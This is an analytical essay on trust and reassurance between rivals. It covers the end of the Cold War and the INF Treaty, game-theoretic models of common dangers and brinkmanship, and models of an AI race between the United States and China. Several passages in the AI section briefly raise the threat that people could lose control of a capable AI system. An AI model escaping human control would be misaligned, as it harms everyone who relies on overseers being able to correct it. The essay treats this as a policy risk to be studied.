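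Other writers put more weight on the leaders. In *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014), James Graham Wilson argues that Gorbachev, Reagan and the American secretary of state George Shultz adapted to events and had no grand design. Shultz, an economist, discussed economic reform with Gorbachev at length in Moscow in April 1987. Wilson thinks such conversations helped persuade Gorbachev that the fiercely anti-communist Reagan administration wanted his reforms to succeed. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, goes further and argues that the two countries would never have withdrawn their missiles without the trust between Reagan and Gorbachev.

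The INF Treaty is hard to use as an example of trust, because it let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine ask whether trust or verification made the agreement possible. Both may have contributed. Inspections reduced what either side could lose if the other cheated, so the treaty required less trust than a bare promise. Americans also learned something about the Soviet government's aims when it admitted inspectors, because doing so meant giving up secrecy that earlier Soviet leaders had considered vital.

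### Which Soviet steps changed American minds

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd used the end of the Cold War to illustrate his theory of reassurance. If the theory is right, American opinion should have changed in response to Soviet gestures that involved a real sacrifice, but not to those that involved little.

To test this, Kydd followed the views expressed by American politicians and commentators and in newspaper editorials. Walsh (2007) summarises his findings in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*. Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop testing nuclear weapons and deploying intermediate-range missiles had little effect on these views. Opinion changed after the Soviet Union accepted the zero option, left Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces and let the Eastern European revolutions happen. The change began on the liberal left and spread to conservatives such as Reagan.

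The INF Treaty was a clear Soviet sacrifice. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Soviet negotiators stopped linking the missiles to SDI, then agreed to scrap the newly deployed SS-23, which by Soviet figures had too short a range for the treaty to cover. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by June 1991, and the Center for History and New Media notes that more than two thirds of them were Soviet. But both sides kept thousands of longer-range warheads, so the treaty hardly reduced the Soviet Union's ability to defend itself. The sacrifice was therefore a suitable size for an early step in Kydd's model.

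McManus and her coauthors, whose article Penn State summarised, think that trust began to grow earlier, through Soviet domestic reforms. In 1985 neither government trusted the other enough to risk a serious arms agreement, but Gorbachev could release a dissident without exposing the Soviet Union to attack. He freed the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, and Shultz recalled that this impressed some of the strongest sceptics. The Soviet Union gave about 1,000 Jews permission to emigrate in 1986 and 80,000 in 1988. Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, allowed public criticism of Stalin, and perestroika, his economic restructuring, legalised some private business.

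Several Western leaders linked the Soviet reforms to better relations between the superpowers. Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they had undeniably improved relations. After reading the Communist Party's reform proposals in May 1988, the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, told Reagan that the Soviet Union "will never be the same". Days later, in Red Square, Reagan said his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era.

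This is good evidence that Soviet domestic reform mattered to Reagan's government, but weaker evidence that the INF Treaty depended on it. Reagan had asked for the zero option in 1981, when he trusted Soviet leaders very little, and a government needs less trust to accept its own terms than to make a concession. The reforms also did not convince everyone. In the autumn of 1988, after Gorbachev had removed several conservatives from power, the CIA's assessment warned that the West would probably face a more active Soviet foreign policy.

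The CIA was then badly wrong about the troop cuts. Two weeks before Gorbachev spoke at the United Nations, American intelligence agencies judged that he preferred to negotiate mutual reductions, and that any apparent one-sided cut would mainly make Soviet units more effective for a long war against NATO. On 7 December he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 of its roughly 5 million troops, and withdraw 50,000 troops and thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe.

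Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, was testifying to a Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke. He had just dismissed a story about very large cuts as unfounded. When news of the cuts arrived, he admitted that if his office had predicted them a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". He said his analysts had struggled to get anyone to consider even a cut of 50,000 or 60,000 troops.

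Gorbachev's aims were still unclear after the speech. In a later intelligence estimate, some analysts saw a fundamental change in Soviet aims, while others thought the Soviet Union wanted a breathing space and might return to its old behaviour once its economy recovered. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical. Bush ordered a long review of policy and did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989.

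A calculation shows why the same signal convinced some officials but not others. Suppose a believer puts the chance that the Soviet Union is security-seeking at 50 per cent, and a sceptic puts it at 10 per cent. Both think a security-seeking Soviet Union would be four times as likely as a greedy one to make the troop cuts, and ten times as likely to give up control of Eastern Europe.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
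|---|---|---|
| Before the speech | 50% | 10% |
| After the troop cuts | 80% | 31% |
| After Eastern Europe | 98% | 82% |

Neither person reasons badly. The troop cuts raise both estimates but leave them slightly further apart, and only the loss of Eastern Europe brings them close together. This loss was especially informative because a Soviet Union that only wanted a breathing space would have tried to keep its buffer. Walsh reports that it substantially strengthened American officials' belief that Soviet aims were cooperative. It was also very risky, which supports Montgomery's argument that states must usually accept vulnerability to prove their motives. Montgomery includes Gorbachev's arms policies among his examples.

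The National Security Archive's editors think that Bush wasted a year in which he could have had dramatic nuclear reductions. The two governments did not sign START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, until July 1991. But the editors have hindsight, and some of their evidence came from Soviet files that Bush's advisers could not read. Gorbachev also withheld the true scale of Soviet military spending, though disclosing it might have helped. He told the Politburo that if it came out, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell", because the cuts would look small beside it.

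Alan Collins examined whether Gorbachev was following GRIT in a 1998 article, and Richard Bitzinger asked in the title of a 1994 article whether arms control succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them. Gorbachev announced his steps in advance and kept taking them without prompt reciprocation, as Osgood advised. But the INF Treaty was a negotiated bargain, and the United States did not reciprocate the testing halt, the step that followed Osgood's plan most closely. The evidence is better for costly steps in general than for Osgood's plan in particular.

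### Why Washington did not demand without limit

According to the deterrence model, Gorbachev's concessions should have led to more demands, and to some extent they did. American negotiators accepted the zero option and then wanted the SS-23s eliminated as well. In 1990 the Bush administration insisted that a united Germany belong to NATO. Gorbachev proposed that it join both alliances, but gave way. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that he had hoped to dissolve the two blocs and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers. He did not accept a settlement on Western terms until the period from 1989 to 1991, as his resources ran out.

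Yet American demands had limits. Walsh writes that Bush's officials worried about exploiting the Soviet Union's weakness and tried to make the German settlement tolerable. They supported a cap on the size of the German army and a transition period in which Soviet troops could stay in eastern Germany. In July 1990 NATO offered non-aggression agreements to its former enemies and declared nuclear weapons a last resort.

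Part of the reason is that the United States already had most of what it wanted. It did not want Soviet territory, and Soviet nuclear weapons would have made trying to take any very dangerous. Bush also wanted Gorbachev to stay in power, and a humiliating demand would have helped the hard-liners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

Gorbachev's concessions also made it harder for Western governments to keep up the pressure. On the day of the UN speech, the Italian defence minister complained to an American envoy that support for military spending was difficult to maintain because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat". Voters in Western democracies had been paying for protection against the Soviet army, so cuts to that army weakened the case for military spending. The deterrence model, by contrast, assumes that a concession makes the other side bolder.

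The United States was much less generous with money. Bush and Scowcroft later called their aid programme for Poland "embarrassingly meager". It included a $100 million fund for private businesses and $15 million to clean up pollution in Krakow. A Senate committee proposed $1.2 billion over three years for Poland and Hungary, but Bush resisted large sums because of the budget deficit. Walsh uses the contrast to argue that changed beliefs are not enough. American leaders agreed that Soviet aims had improved and that NATO should be reformed, but disagreed about who should pay for aid.

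Gorbachev's concessions were also harder to reverse than what he received in return. In February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker told him that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. The treaty on German unification barred foreign troops from the former East Germany but did not rule out NATO's expansion further east, and from 1999 NATO admitted former Soviet allies. Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about what Baker's words covered. Bush's government may have been sincere, but it could not bind later administrations.

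### What one case can support

No one can completely separate the main causes of the Cold War's end, because they overlapped in the 1980s. The Soviet economy weakened while American forces grew, and Gorbachev, a reformer with new ideas, took office while both changes were under way. Kramer argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* that even if every archive opened, the evidence could not fully vindicate either an explanation based on power or one based on ideology.

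Comparing leaders within the case helps a little. Chernenko and Gorbachev faced nearly the same economy and the same American forces, but only Gorbachev made large concessions. This suggests that the leader mattered, though Chernenko governed for just 13 months and never saw the deficits of 1988. Reagan and Bush received many of the same Soviet signals, but Bush's advisers took longer to believe them, which suggests that the recipient's starting opinion also mattered.

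Khrushchev cut the Soviet army by nearly 2 million men between 1955 and 1958 but persuaded few Americans of his good intentions. Gorbachev's announced cut was only a quarter as large. But he had already signed a treaty with inspections, begun to leave Afghanistan and loosened controls at home, and he took tanks out of the countries from which the Soviet Union could have attacked NATO. The comparison supports the view that a rival pays more attention to what kind of forces a state gives up, and to what else it is doing, than to the number of soldiers it cuts.

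Gorbachev never faced a weak United States, so the case cannot show that reassurance would have worked without American strength behind it. Nor is it evidence that strength would have worked without a Soviet leader willing to take risks, because the build-up had brought no concessions like his before he took office. The case is also a poor guide to rising powers. Gorbachev made his largest concessions when his country was declining and could expect worse terms if it waited, whereas a rising state has reason to wait for better terms.

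## How a common danger changes the choice

At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Each still wanted advantages over the other, but each also feared a war that would ruin both countries. A common danger like this is a harm that would fall on both rivals and that their competition makes more likely. It gives even a greedy state a reason to hold back. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how large the danger is and how much of it one side can remove by itself.

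### Adding the danger to the payoffs

Suppose two greedy states have the same payoffs as before, except that both also lose *d* whenever either races. This is an expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would lower each state's payoff by 20 makes *d* equal to 2.

| Two greedy states | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1 − *d*, 2 − *d* |
| **A races** | 2 − *d*, −1 − *d* | −*d*, −*d* |

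If B holds back, A gets 1 from holding back and 2 − *d* from racing, so even a greedy A prefers mutual restraint once *d* is above 1. But if B races, A gets −1 − *d* from holding back and −*d* from racing, so A races however large the danger is. B has already created the danger, and if A held back it would face that danger and lose to B as well. When *d* is above 1, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

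A's choice now depends on the chance, *q*, that B will hold back. On average, holding back is worth *q* − (1 − *q*)(1 + *d*) to A, and racing is worth *q*(2 − *d*) − (1 − *q*)*d*. The difference is *qd* − 1, so A should hold back only if *q* is at least 1/*d*. If *d* is 1.25, A has to be 80 per cent sure that B will hold back. If *d* is 2, the threshold is 50 per cent, the same as for a security-seeking state that faces no common danger. If *d* is 5, it is 20 per cent.

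Under a common danger, reassurance can change what even a greedy state does, because that state will hold back if it expects the other side to. The spiral model's remedy can therefore work on a rival it was not meant for. The deterrence model's warning still applies, since holding back alone remains the worst outcome.

Now suppose that each racer adds *d*/2 to both sides' losses. If B holds back, A gets 1 from holding back and 2 − *d*/2 from racing. If B races, A gets −1 − *d*/2 from holding back and −*d* from racing. When *d* is above 2, holding back is better in both cases, so A doesn't need to trust B. When *d* is below 2, A races whatever B does, because racing alone creates only half the danger. So when each racer adds to the danger, a moderate danger restrains a greedy state less and a severe danger restrains it more.

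Some dangers arise only if both sides press on. The game is then "chicken", named after the contest in which two drivers steer towards each other until one swerves. The table shows a greedy state's payoffs when *d* is 4.

| What creates the danger | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either racer creates all of it | 1 | −2 | −5 | −4 | Do what the rival does |
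| Each racer adds half | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Hold back |
| Only two racers together create it | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 | Do the opposite of what the rival does |

These results differ because A's restraint removes a different share of the danger in each case when B is racing. It removes none if either racer alone creates all the danger, half if each adds half, and all of it in chicken, where the danger arises only if both race. Chicken also reverses the effect of trust. With these numbers, a greedy state should race if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, so a state that looks certain to hold back encourages a greedy rival to race.

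### Nuclear war and common security

In the 1950s, Americans who said their country shared interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis explains how a group of strategists made the idea respectable. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even "potential enemies" could cooperate over their military forces, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. They also argued that arms control and good military policy had largely the same aims.

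The early writers on arms control worried mainly about what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that prefers peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked. Each side may therefore be safer if the other's missiles could survive an attack, since a rival that can retaliate later has no need to strike first. Jervis notes that these writers rarely went so far as to say that the United States would benefit if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy.

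A government can reduce this danger without waiting for its rival. When the United States began sending nuclear missiles to sea in submarines in 1960, a surprise attack on it became less attractive, and it had less reason to fire early in a crisis. The step made sense whatever the Soviet Union did, as restraint does in the example where each side adds half the danger. Large cuts in the number of missiles were harder, because either country could destroy the other with what remained.

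In *Common Security* (1982), an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, whose members included Cyrus Vance and Georgy Arbatov, argued that NATO and the Warsaw Pact each had to care about the other's security because a nuclear war would destroy both. One of its proposals was to remove battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip reaching 150 kilometres either side of the border between the alliances in central Europe. Commanders close to the front might otherwise fire such weapons early for fear of losing them.

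NATO did not adopt the proposal. Its governments relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks, and they wanted Soviet leaders to fear that an invasion would turn into a nuclear war. They agreed with the commission that both sides would lose such a war, but they were using that danger to deter an invasion.

Jervis has a different reservation about arms control. He finds it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began if they could have returned to the prewar terms. States usually fight over territory, dominance or ideology, and making their weapons less vulnerable does not settle those disputes. If he is right, a common danger gives rivals a reason to manage their conflict but may do little to end it.

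### Danger as leverage

No government could believably threaten to destroy itself over Berlin or Cuba. Schelling pointed out that it could instead make "the threat that leaves something to chance" by taking a limited step that might get out of hand. Using a shared risk to make the other side give way is called brinkmanship.

Suppose a war would do each side 100 units of harm, and winning a dispute is worth 3 units to A and 1 to B. Neither would choose war, but A would accept up to a 3 per cent risk of it to avoid giving way, while B would accept only 1 per cent. If A takes a step that creates a 2 per cent risk of war unless someone yields, B should yield. Making war twice as harmful does not help B, because the maximum risks they would accept fall to 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, and A can still win by creating a smaller risk.

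The Cuban missile crisis showed that such risks were real. On 27 October 1962, a local Soviet officer ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down over Cuba, against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes that this convinced Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, Kennedy feared human error more than Khrushchev's intentions.

Fear of losing control made both leaders careful, so removing that fear could have made them bolder. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called a version of this problem the "stability-instability paradox", in which each side might feel safer starting a smaller war if neither could rationally start a nuclear one. Jervis thinks the problem is less serious than the paradox implies, because no one can be sure that a small war won't escalate. But he accepts that arms control could make crises seem so safe that leaders would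 start more of them and take bolder steps to pressure each other.

### Models of a race to build AI

Artificial intelligence may pose a newer common danger. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable system, and that developers in a hurry would take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential model of this problem. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a team that cuts safety to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

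Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Each values winning safely at 1 and seeing its rival win safely at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. The leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The follower can overtake only by choosing safety just below *s* − 0.3, for an expected payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better when *s* is above 0.3/*e*, so the leader cannot choose more safety than that without being overtaken. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 per cent. If neither team is ahead, both cut safety to zero.

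Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more enmity, and often more teams, made disaster more likely. More information about capabilities also raised the risk, partly because teams that know they are closely matched have the most reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. The two firms in their model keep adjusting their speed, whereas the teams in the earlier model choose their level of safety only once. A firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond, but if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, the rival can build a lead first.

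In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has advanced beyond it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is moderate, both are possible. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader can reduce the danger by pausing, even while its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

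*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating alone therefore brings an extra gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*.

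Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, so the extra gain is 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 3, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A country should then hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that the other will too. This threshold is the extra gain divided by *c*, which is the 1/*d* rule applied to a different prize.

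Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Suppose the extra gain is 2 and *c* is only 1, so that both would accelerate in a single round. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it alone accelerates. If each country would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating in every later round, both hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50 per cent. Above that, the game will probably end before the other country can retaliate. Restraint may therefore be easiest to arrange while AGI still seems distant, although rivals feel the least need for it then.

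Their model assumes that one accelerating country creates the whole danger, and they acknowledge that the results would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines that possibility for three companies. Each company's research adds to the danger, but the company considers only the harm it would suffer itself. In Gan's main example, racing companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited them all would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts.

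A common danger restrains a racer less than a private one because some of the harm falls on its rival. Gan's companies are in the position of a greedy state when each racer adds *d*/2 to each side's loss and *d* is below 2. Each racer causes a total loss of *d* but considers only its own half. If it suffered the whole loss itself, it would hold back once *d* exceeded 1. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety.

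### Is the race a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, undermines itself. Supporters of racing say the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Good security makes an attack more likely, while poor security lets the rival steal the results and keep up. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government.

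One analysis concludes that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

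The 11 per cent depends entirely on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate the game. They also assume that states care above all about survival, which makes those states much like security-seeking ones even without the common danger. When either racer creates a common danger of 4, a security-seeking state needs only 17 per cent confidence in its rival, and a greedy state needs 25 per cent.

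In a less encouraging example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement could reverse the decision only by bringing the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, but that is doubtful while companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to ordinary customers.

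Whether mutual restraint is stable depends on the value of winning as well as the size of the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that disaster would replace the prize, not just reduce it. Restraint then becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent if disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50 per cent if it would be only as bad as winning is good.

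How bad it would be to lose does not affect that boundary, but it does affect how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose winning is worth 1 and disaster, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, is worth −9. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that the rival will too. If losing is as bad as disaster, it must be at least 80 per cent sure. A politician who says that defeat would mean the end of the nation therefore makes restraint harder, even if everyone agrees about the danger.

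*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner takes nearly everything, racing is the only rational strategy even if the shared risk is existential, and that someone must deter the deployment of uncertified systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leaders can use models to see which beliefs lead to which result, but not to determine how much winning is worth.

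### When the rivals disagree about the danger

The RAND study assumes that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that A puts *d* at 4 and B puts it at 0.5, and that the full danger arises even if only one of them races. B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, because its payoff is −4 if it races and −5 if it doesn't. One unconcerned government can therefore start a race that the other thinks may be disastrous.

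In that case, A has to persuade B that the danger exists. Promising not to exploit B's restraint would not help, since B is not racing out of fear of A. But A would like B to slow down whether or not the danger is real, so B has reason to suspect that A is exaggerating. A warning is especially weak evidence when the government giving it is still racing, although a government that feared the danger would also keep racing if it expected its rival to.

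If each racer adds half the danger, the more worried side is easier to exploit. When B races, A gets −3 from holding back and −4 from racing, so it holds back. B thinks it has gained 1.75. Admitting fear can therefore help a government in a stag hunt, where it reassures a rival that also wants mutual restraint, but harm it in chicken, where the rival learns that the government will back down.

Both governments might also be wrong about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can really do. An exaggerated fear of losing control of it could help rivals cooperate, but one of them could attack if it overestimates the threat from the other's new weapons.

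### When a lead seems to buy safety

Some people who take the danger seriously still favour racing, because they expect the leader to have time for precautions. Suppose that A and B both put *d* at 4, but each believes that if it raced alone, it would be careful enough to reduce the loss to 0.5. Each then expects 1.5 from racing alone, compared with 1 from mutual restraint. If the other races, each will race too, because −4 is better than −5. The two governments are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though both fear the danger, because each trusts only itself to handle it.

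A lead can sometimes increase safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices, and those behind chose unsafe development more often. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a related finding by Stafford and colleagues that investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

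In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present another argument for speed before rejecting the case for racing. Researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could do some of the research, so slowing AI down would also slow safety work. If this were entirely true, racing would add little to the danger, *d* would be small, and the case for restraint would be much weaker. It is probably partly true, which makes *d* harder to estimate.

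Experts also disagree about how speed affects relations between states. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in that volume that competition is already making companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government trying to win has reasons to keep its progress secret.

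A large lead could also provoke the attack it was supposed to make unnecessary. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. The possibility of a sudden breakthrough or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable, while a growing risk of misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to deter either country from trying to dominate the other with AI. This is brinkmanship again, and each side must judge correctly how close the other is to a breakthrough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

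## Which model fits US–China competition in AI?

Models of an AI race start from assumptions about what the two governments want. For the United States and China, people disagree about those aims more than anything else, and specialists were arguing over China's aims long before AI became part of the debate.

### China's aims in general

In *What Does China Want?* (International Security, 2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argue that China is a status quo power, concerned mostly with the stability of its regime. They traced the phrases "struggle", "the rise of the East and the decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States" through about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by President Xi Jinping. They conclude that China's aims are long-standing and limited, and mainly concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. If they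 are right, a hostile American military posture in the Pacific creates unnecessary tension.

Rush Doshi had also drawn on Communist Party texts in *The Long Game* (2021) but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that China first tried to blunt American power in Asia, then tried to build its own order there, and since about 2016 has been trying to displace the United States worldwide.

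A greedy China would also deny any intention of replacing the United States, so officials' repeated denials are weak evidence for Kang, Wong and Chan's view that China's aims are limited. Their list of limited aims is also broad. They say the rest of the region has agreed that Taiwan is Chinese, but governments can accept that claim in diplomacy without accepting an invasion. And a state can have limited aims and still be greedy. If China wanted only Taiwan, it would want far less than Hitler did, but it might prefer taking the island to mutual restraint even if it felt safe.

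Settling whether China's aims are regional or global would not settle the dispute about AI. China might want AI that could win a war over Taiwan even if its aims were purely regional, and if it had global aims, it might not think superintelligence was the way to achieve them.

### The case that talk of a race could start one

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the spiral model to AI. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that Americans increasingly talk as if it were. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. If Chinese leaders decide that the United States is trying to build a decisive weapon, they may feel compelled to start a race they had not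 planned. American officials would then take the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right about China.

Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the language used about the AI race. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had inside information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats.

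Those who argue that China is not racing acknowledge that their evidence is mainly how China talks and behaves in public. They add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This is reasonable evidence against a crash programme, because a large one would be hard to hide completely, but it is weaker evidence about what China would do if it thought superintelligence was close.

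Some Chinese scholars also describe a spiral. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao (2025) applies John Herz's account of the security dilemma to AI. No binding treaty governs the technology, and each country is unsure what the other intends. Washington has tightened export controls and restricted Chinese firms in the name of national security, and people in China see these measures as an attempt to contain their country and preserve American dominance. Xiao also notes that Chinese industrial plans alarmed American officials in the first place.

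Xiao's account is useful evidence of how the competition looks from Beijing, but a scholar in a greedy state might well describe it the same way. Xiao says more about American measures that frighten China than about Chinese measures that frighten others, which is the sort of blind spot the spiral model predicts in either country.

### The case for staying ahead

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and the physicist Michael Hochberg apply the deterrence model. They say that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that China is investing in the means to pursue its own, including the means to invade Taiwan. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, and the machines that make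 them.

Supporters of the deterrence model see China's support for international rules on AI as a reason for suspicion. They argue that China expects American companies to obey any rules, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone down.

The second point is a good one because it explains why Chinese support for limits is hard to interpret. Suppose that China, if it were behind, would support limits 90 per cent of the time if it were security-seeking and 80 per cent if it were greedy. An American who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw China support limits, should be only 53 per cent confident that it is security-seeking. If China were ahead, a greedy government would have more to lose from limits and might support them only 30 per cent of the time. If a security-seeking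 government would still support them 90 per cent of the time, the same statement would raise the American's estimate to 75 per cent. So Chinese support for limits reveals little about China's motives at present, but it is not evidence of greed.

Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as evidence that China would cheat. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a closer precedent. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. That convention had no inspections. The INF Treaty had many, and the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles it banned. The record therefore suggests that compliance depends heavily on what inspectors can see, which may not be much in the case of AI.

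Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different reason for staying ahead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by slowing down for safety work at the most dangerous moment. It could then negotiate safety rules with China from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, and that it would then accept American rules or the United States could disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety work. They doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it is pursuing global dominance in AI.

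### Being firm about chips and cooperative about safety

Someone who thinks policy should depend on a rival's motives can judge China's motives separately on each issue. The Chinese government may be greedy about Taiwan and still be afraid of losing control of AI, and the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike AI systems that do not obey it. The sensible policy might then be to stand firm on Taiwan and cooperate on keeping AI under control.

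Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed something like this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps towards slower development: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) is mostly about American legislation, but it restates the third step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It rejects a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

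Critics on both sides of the older argument have objected. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes the September plan for helping a rival that might not slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

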